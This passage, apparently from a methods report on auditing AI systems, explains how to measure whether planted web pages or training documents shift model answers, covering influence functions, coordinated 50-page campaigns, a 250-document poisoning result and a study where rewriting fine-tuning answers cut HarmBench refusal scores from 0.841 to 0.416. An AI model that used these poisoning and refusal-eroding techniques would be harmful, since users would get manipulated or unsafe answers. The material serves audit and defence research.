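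A page planted in pretraining data is usually a much harder case, because the learning rate is high for most of the run and many thousands of steps may follow. The method should work best for text added late in mid-training or during fine-tuning, when the learning rate is low and few steps remain. Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that estimates the size of each example's error without retraining. In small image models, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors, so an auditor could use something similar to decide which scores to trust.

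### Deleting an example or rewriting it

If influence scores correctly predict the effects of changing a training example's weight, deleting top-ranked examples should change the model more than deleting random ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this in four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They ranked fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on how likely the models were to decline unanswerable questions, and selected the top and bottom 2.5%. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight or rewrote their answers, and fine-tuned each model again from the same starting point, with the data in the same order.

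Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, and sometimes moved the model in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent dose-response pattern either. Rewriting the answers worked much better. The models declined questions more often when the new answers declined, and less often when the new answers attempted the question. Rewriting random examples had a smaller effect.

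The researchers repeated the experiment with harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. The unaltered model scored 0.841 on HarmBench, a test of whether models resist such requests. Deleting the top-ranked examples, which should have supported refusal, lowered the score to 0.825, but deleting random examples lowered it further, to 0.806. Rewriting the top-ranked examples to encourage compliance lowered the score to 0.416, while rewriting random examples lowered it to 0.631. On another set of harmful requests, however, rewriting random examples had nearly as large an effect as rewriting the top-ranked ones.

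Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting an example does not test the formula's prediction, because it changes what the example teaches. Their results therefore support using influence scores to choose which examples to edit. They offer much less support to an auditor who wants to know what a document did, since the auditor must estimate how the model would behave without it. Deletion probably did so little partly because the remaining 97.5% of the data included other examples that taught the same behaviour.

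### Fifty pages with the same claim

A campaign deliberately creates the same kind of redundancy as the museum's page and the travel guide in the earlier example. Suppose someone plants 50 near-identical pages that praise a fictitious supplement, and any one of them is enough to teach the model the claim. Removing one page changes nothing, because the others still supply the claim. The 50 leave-one-out effects therefore add up to zero, even though removing all 50 pages removes the claim.

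The problem also arises when no single page is enough on its own. For example, let a single 0 stand for the rest of the training data and fifty 1s for the planted pages. Their average is 50/51, or 0.980. Removing one of the 1s lowers the average by 0.0004, but removing all fifty lowers it to 0. The influence function adds up the individual effects, so it predicts a total fall of 0.019, about one fiftieth of the actual fall.

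Real models can behave similarly. In Souly and colleagues' larger models, 250 planted documents had about as much effect as 500, so removing half of the 500 would have barely changed the effect.

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how redundancy affects attribution. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a new programming function that always returns the same value, and varied the number of differently worded documents about each fact from 1 to 50. For a fact with N documents, they counted how many of those documents were among the N ranked highest for a question about the fact.

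With one document per fact, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time, and EK-FAC 70%. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them, and EK-FAC 45%. Adding documents that resembled the question but contained no relevant information reduced TRAK's success rate to almost zero. BM25 did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

Part of the explanation is that the gradient shrinks once a model has learned a claim well. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of p, the gradient of the usual loss is

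(1 − p) × the gradient of −log(p ÷ (1 − p))

At p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient to 1% of what it would otherwise be. The words that state the claim then contribute almost nothing to the document's score, while the less predictable words around them contribute more. Yu and colleagues therefore drop the factor and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, these two changes raised the success rate of a simple gradient comparison from 1% to 100%.

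Yu and colleagues treat the low scores as a failure, which they are if the goal is to find sources. But the scores may be correct as estimates of leave-one-out effects, because removing one of 50 documents would hardly matter. Without the factor 1 − p, the score no longer estimates the effect of changing a document's weight in the original training, but it is better at finding documents that matter as a group. On an existing set of real facts, the researchers removed the highest-ranked documents and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK used the changed loss, compared with 8% when it used the original loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%.

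The linear datamodeling score would probably not reveal the problem with campaigns. If each subset contains a random half of the training data, the chance that it contains none of the 50 pages is 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. Every retrained model would learn the claim, so the test would never compare a model trained on some of the campaign's pages with one trained on none of them. A method could get a high score even if it missed the campaign's entire effect.

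Applying the formula to the whole group does not solve this. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) describes how to give extra weight to a group of examples, but the linear version adds their gradients together, as in the example of the fifty 1s. To measure a campaign's effect, a developer has to remove all its pages and retrain. That requires knowing which pages belong together, even if they use different wording and appear on different websites. The changed loss could help the developer find them, and retraining without them would then give an estimate of their joint effect.

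### What an auditor needs

Influence functions require the model's parameters and its training data. A developer has both, and so does anyone who works with a fully open model such as Olmo. An outside auditor of ChatGPT or Gemini has neither, so must rely on experiments with published text.

The method also covers only training. If an assistant repeats a claim from a page that it has just fetched, the page may not be in the training data at all. An influence function would still rank the training documents, and some harmless document would come first. The auditor should therefore check whether the model makes the claim with search switched off before looking for its source in the training data. (Deleting retrieved documents one at a time, as described earlier, covers the other case.)

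Even when the claim comes from training, a high rank is weak evidence by itself, because some document always ranks first. The formula can also score documents that the model never trained on, by estimating the effect of adding them. A developer could compare the suspected documents' scores with those of similar documents that were randomly left out of the training data. The developer could also insert documents at random, as in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, to test how well the scores match measured effects.

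An influence function can search the entire training set for the source of an odd recommendation or an unusually warm description of a government, so it can find planted content that nobody suspected, including pages planted years earlier. A lift study measures only the effect of text that the researcher has already chosen. BM25 can do some of this searching with a tiny fraction of the computation, so an auditor should try it first. BM25 is least likely to help when the planted text influenced the answer without sharing its words, as the scene with Hal did.

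## What the designs share, where they differ, and how to size an audit

Almost all the studies covered so far try to estimate how an AI system's output would differ if a certain text were missing. They differ in where they get the output without that text, and a few have no such output to compare against. The table compares the main cases. Its cost column gives the work involved rather than a price.

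| Design and case | Where the counterfactual comes from | Unit assigned | Outcome | Who can run it | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost ads on Google's network | Users who would have seen the ad | User, at random | Site visits, sales | The ad platform | Logging, but no placebo ads | Sales are very noisy |
| Invented topics (Liu and colleagues) | A check that no engine knew the topic | Topic, chosen by the researchers | Citation, marker | Anyone who can publish | Writing articles, daily questions | Says little about contested topics |
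| Replayed searches (Selvam and Ghosh) | The same conversation with another order or layout | Every pair of documents gets every version | Citation | Anyone with access to a model | 452 answers, plus preparation | Leaves out crawling and ranking |
| Pravda audits | None | None | Repeated claim, link | Anyone | Several hundred answers | Gives a rate, not a lift |
| Rewritten pages on glasp.co | The site's other pages and the earlier trend | One group of pages, not at random | Visits from ChatGPT | The website owner | Visitor records | The two groups already behaved differently |
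| State media: Llama 2 experiment | Versions trained on other text or none | Version of the model | Which answer is more favourable | Anyone with an open model and processors | A few short training runs | Concentrated text, added last |
| State media: language audits | Answers in English | None | Which answer is more favourable | Anyone | Thousands of questions | Languages differ in other ways |
| Coin-flip pairs in OLMo 2 (Banaei and colleagues) | Held-out partners and an untreated model | Document, at random | Log-likelihood | Developers, or users of a fully open model | One run of 50 billion tokens | Doesn't measure answers |
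| The 250-document experiment | The same model without the trigger, and other doses | Training run, by dose | Perplexity | A well-funded laboratory | 72 trained models | A narrow behaviour in fairly small models |
| Influence functions | A formula applied to the trained model | None | Any smooth measure of the output | Whoever has the model and its data | A gradient for every document | Misses the joint effect of redundant pages |

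The designs with the best controls often measure outcomes that users never see. The coin flips in OLMo 2 leave little doubt about what caused the measured outcome, but that outcome is log-likelihood. The Pravda audits count false claims in answers, which matter to users, but have nothing to compare the count with. Studies of invented topics come closest to combining a good control with an outcome users see, though only for subjects that nobody would otherwise ask about.

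### Four kinds of validity

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences to describe how such studies can go wrong. For a test of planted content, they amount to these questions:

- Statistical validity: is the estimate reliable, or could chance have produced it?
- Internal validity: did the text cause the difference?
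- External validity: would the effect be the same in the system the auditor cares about?
- Construct validity: do the treatment and the outcome match the question? A study of what users are told fails here if it only counts links.

Passing one of these tests doesn't help with the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which concerns trials that give some people access to an AI system, warns that even a sound causal result does not automatically extend to other tasks or versions of the system. It also asks researchers to report the effect of being offered access separately from the effect on those who used it. An audit should likewise report the total effect of planted content separately from its effect when the system retrieves it.

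The ideal experiment on training data would train a full-sized model several times with the planted text and several times without it, but almost nobody can afford that. König and colleagues examine three cheaper strategies and conclude that each saves computation by relying on an assumption that may be false.

One strategy is to use a proxy, such as a smaller model. The comparison is still a proper experiment, but its result applies to the large model only if the effect stays the same or changes predictably with size. Such predictions sometimes work very well. König and colleagues cite developers who accurately predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But predictions often fail when the training data or settings change, and researchers can't detect the failure from small models alone. Anyone who applies the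 250-document result to a commercial model is assuming that the effect stays the same or changes predictably.

Researchers may also use a proxy for the treatment, adding text to a finished model because training a new one costs too much. They then risk measuring a different effect. In privacy research, for example, fine-tuning a model repeatedly on the same documents makes it leak more of them than a single pass during pretraining would. The Llama 2 experiment has a similar construct validity problem because it added the state-scripted articles last and in a concentrated dose.

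Observational studies use existing models without training any. They have to assume that nothing else explains the difference they find, which the data cannot confirm. König and colleagues give the example of newer models that reach a given benchmark score with less computation. Better architectures might explain this, but developers have also been choosing training data that resemble the benchmarks more closely. The comparison of Chinese and English answers about China has the same weakness, and asking more questions would not remove it.

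The third strategy treats documents within a single training run as separate experimental units. It assumes no interference between documents, although they all change the same parameters. The spillover between arXiv papers in OLMo 2 shows how badly that assumption can fail. Matched pairs address interference on average, but they don't reveal the effect of any single document. König and colleagues also put influence functions in this group. These can estimate the effects of single documents, but only by assuming that slightly changing a document's weight approximates removing it. A high linear datamodeling score doesn't establish that.

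König and colleagues recommend using several strategies in parallel. If a single study combines two strategies, however, its conclusion depends on both sets of assumptions. Their framework covers only the problems that a shortcut adds, so a study that follows it will still measure the wrong thing if the original outcome was a poor choice.

### Sizing an audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a new web page can change the advice an AI search engine gives about board games. Each topic is one real game, and each page makes an honest case that the game is best with three players. The auditor measures the share of answers that recommend three players, which is 20% in a pilot without the page. The auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, using a two-sided test at the 5% level.

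If p₀ and p₁ are the two rates, the number of independent answers needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. Rates of 0.20 and 0.25 require about 1,090 answers per group, or 2,180 in total. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, can do this calculation.

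The number of answers needed rises quickly as the effect gets smaller. If the engine fetched the page half as often and the lift were 2.5 points, the auditor would need about 4,200 answers per group. Classification errors also raise the number. If the classifier misses 10% of the answers that recommend three players and wrongly counts 5% of the others, the measured lift falls from 5 points to 4.25, and the auditor needs about 1,590 answers per group.

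### Repeating the same question

The formula assumes independent answers, but ten answers to the same question are not independent. For example, the engine may nearly always recommend three players for one game and almost never for another. A within-question correlation of 0.5 means that half the variation in answers comes from differences between questions and half from chance differences between answers to the same question.

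Survey statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of language models' values, also uses. For m answers per question and a within-question correlation of ρ, it is

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With ten answers per question and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 9, or 5.5. The auditor then needs about 6,000 answers per group, from 600 questions. The table shows the requirement for other numbers of repeats.

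| Answers per question | Design effect | Questions per group | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 820 | 1,640 |
| 5 | 3 | 655 | 3,270 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 550 | 55,000 |

Even with unlimited repeats, the auditor would need about 545 questions in each group. Repeating a question gives a more precise estimate of how the engine answers it, but no information about other questions users might ask. A few repeats are still useful because they let the auditor estimate the correlation.

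An auditor who ignored the correlation and treated the 6,000 answers as independent would get a significant result about 40% of the time, instead of 5%, if the page had no effect. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the answers to each question first and calculating the standard error from those averages. Related questions need a further adjustment. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

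An auditor using a programming interface might set the model's temperature to zero to remove random variation. Miller advises against this, partly because it can increase the differences between questions. A temperature of zero could also hide the effect completely. If a page raises the chance of recommending three players from 20% to 25%, but another answer is still the most likely, a model that always gives its most likely answer would seem unaffected.

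Repeats help much more when the model can answer the same question both with and without the page, because stable differences between questions then cancel out. In Miller's example, two models answer the same 198 questions. Increasing the number of answers from one to ten lowers the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (The example contains a slip in one variance, and the corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8.)

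For the board games, suppose the page's effect varies between questions with a standard deviation of 15 points. With one answer to each version, the auditor would need about 615 questions, but with ten answers to each, 125 would be enough. This design requires control over what the model reads, so it wouldn't work for someone who publishes a page on the live web, since they can't remove it for every second answer.

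### Randomising topics

The auditor publishes one page per game, and the engine can fetch it for any question about that game. The auditor therefore has to choose at random which games get a page. If individual questions were randomized instead, a question in the control group could still bring up the page. The analysis also has to group the answers by game. *GYROval* cites work by economists showing that the way researchers sample units and assign the treatment determines which observations they should group together.

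Suppose the auditor asks five questions about each game and collects two answers to each. Answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, and answers to different questions about the same game have a correlation of 0.3. With k questions per game, the design effect is

1 + 0.5(m − 1) + 0.3m(k − 1) = 1 + 0.5 + 2.4 = 3.9

The auditor now needs about 4,250 answers per group, covering 425 games. With 100 games per group, the audit could reliably detect a rise of about 11 points but would probably miss a 5-point rise. With one game per group, the auditor could not separate the effect of the page from the differences between the two games, no matter how many answers they collected.

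Asking the questions both before and after publication can greatly reduce the number of games needed. If a game's average before publication has a correlation of 0.8 with its average afterwards, adjusting for the earlier average removes 64% of the variance, and about 153 games per group would be enough. The auditor could also pair similar games and flip a coin to assign one from each pair to each group, as Banaei and colleagues did with documents.

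In very small audits, the usual methods for grouped data also understate the uncertainty because there are too few groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 groups. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups gave intervals of the right width at every sample size.

Selvam and Ghosh had 113 pairs of documents, but some of their questions concerned the same fact, which left 89 independent groups. They calculate that this gave them 80% power to detect an effect on whether the model cited a document at all only if the effect was about 8.5 points or more. Their estimate of 4.5 points for headings and lists therefore does not rule out an effect large enough to matter to a publisher.

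Once the pages are online and the search engine has had time to find them, the auditor asks about all the games over the same days and in random order. Whoever classifies the answers should not know which games have pages. Games whose page the engine never fetched stay in the analysis.

Suppose the audit covers 425 games with a page and 425 without, and three players are recommended in 25.9% of answers about games with a page and 20.4% of answers about games without one. The lift is 5.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 9. If the engine fetched the page for a quarter of the answers about games with one, and the page affected only those answers, the lift among them is 22 points, with an interval of roughly 8 to 36. Testing ten engines separately would create ten chances of a false alarm, and a simple correction for this raises the number of answers needed from each engine by about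 70%.

An audit using an invented game would need far fewer answers. If a claim never appears in an engine's answers without the planted page and appears in 5% of them with it, 32 independent answers with the page give an 80% chance of seeing the claim at least once, and one appearance is enough to establish an effect.

### What a search company could do

A search company could apply the ghost-ad design described earlier by randomly withholding pages that its system has retrieved and logging each case, but outsiders cannot.

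The company could also run the comparison without changing what anyone sees. For a random sample of questions, it could send the user the ordinary answer and generate others in the background with the page removed. If the model might have searched differently after reading the page, the background run would have to repeat the later searches too. The company could then use the efficient paired design on real questions, and could also remove all the pages of a suspected campaign together. It would need to show users different answers only if it wanted to measure clicks, purchases or beliefs.

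Companies rarely, if ever, publish tests of this kind. The nearest example is a Google experiment on ordinary search. *Our experiment on the value of European news content* (Liu, 2025), by Google's director of economics, reports that the company removed European news for 1% of users in eight EU countries. *Google says experiment shows news has ‘no measurable impact’ on ad revenue* (Tobitt, 2025) adds that the test ran from 14 November to 31 January and covered more than 13,000 web domains. People visited Google slightly less often, and its advertising revenue did not measurably change.

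Google's test of dropping news used random withholding on a large scale, but Google reported the effect on its business rather than on what users learned. Google ran the test while negotiating with publishers over copyright, and Maher (2025) describes objections to the design in *Google news revenue research ‘self serving’, ‘pure propaganda’ say industry experts*. An eleven-week test also can't show how people would behave if they knew that Google had dropped news for good.

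Other companies have run randomised tests of AI search itself. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) describes a test on 1% of Baidu's search traffic, in which users of a new AI system changed their queries 1.45% less often than users of the old one. *Inventory-Grounded Policy-Level Optimization for Training-Free AI Search* (2026) reports a 14-day test with about 200,000 users, in which a new method raised the click rate by 3.17%. The researchers also checked results for 1,000 queries and found 38.9% fewer bad cases with the new method. Both tests compared versions of a search system, so they don't measure any source's influence. But a company that can divide its users at random and check samples of the results already has much of what it needs to measure that.

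Tools for website owners can be much weaker. Adobe's *Impact Measurement Engine* measures how often AI systems cite a group of pages before and after a change, and recommends changing at least 20 pages at once. Its documentation describes no control group. Adobe says that seasonality can't affect the citation rate because the prompts stay the same. Fixed prompts do rule out changes in what users ask, but other changes between the two measurements, such as model updates, can still affect the rate. Leaving a random half of the selected pages unchanged would improve the test with little extra work.

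Withholding content from users also raises ethical questions. In an earlier experiment, Google showed at least 160,000 people in Australia a different ranking of news websites, which an article in The Conversation criticised as a covert experiment on humans. The objection is strongest when the withheld page might have been useful, such as a safety warning. Generating the alternative answers in the background avoids most of this problem.

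### Planting text without doing harm

Live experiments have the opposite ethical problem, since they add text that may be false. Real users can find it, other websites can copy it, and a crawler can save it for a training set. Besides avoiding sensitive subjects, Liu and colleagues planned to delete the posts they controlled within four weeks of each phase, put disclaimers on any they could still edit, and watched for copies. They questioned the engines again to see whether the material still appeared. They also reported their findings to all ten AI companies or services, six of which acknowledged the report, and withheld the templates they used to write the articles.

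These precautions reduce the harm but can't undo publication. The researchers did not control the 13 posts they bought for $14, so they could only ask the vendor and the websites to remove them. They also published conflicting articles about real travel destinations, one of which mentioned petroleum pollution. If such a claim is false, real businesses could lose customers even if it stays online for only a few weeks. Publishing a made-up protocol for spacecraft fuel tanks is easier to defend, because hardly anyone will act on it.

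Larger samples make the ethical problem worse. If the board-game pages contained false claims, an audit with enough power to detect a five-point rise would put 425 such pages online. A smaller audit would do less damage but might not produce a useful result. Auditors therefore have a good reason to plant honest opinions or accurate information on contested topics instead, even though engines may treat false claims differently, especially when other pages contradict them.

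Researchers can study false claims more safely in a sandbox, such as a set of saved search results or a closed collection of documents with its own search engine, though these leave out some or all of the crawling and ranking. To study false text in training data, researchers can train a model on it and never release that model.

Withdrawal requires no new text, because it measures the influence of pages that already exist, including pages written to influence AI systems. A website owner can take down a random half of a set of comparable pages, or block search crawlers from reading them, wait until the stored copies are gone, and then compare AI systems' answers on the subjects of the two halves. The owner has to be willing to lose some visitors for a while, and a company whose pages are false may not want to measure their influence.
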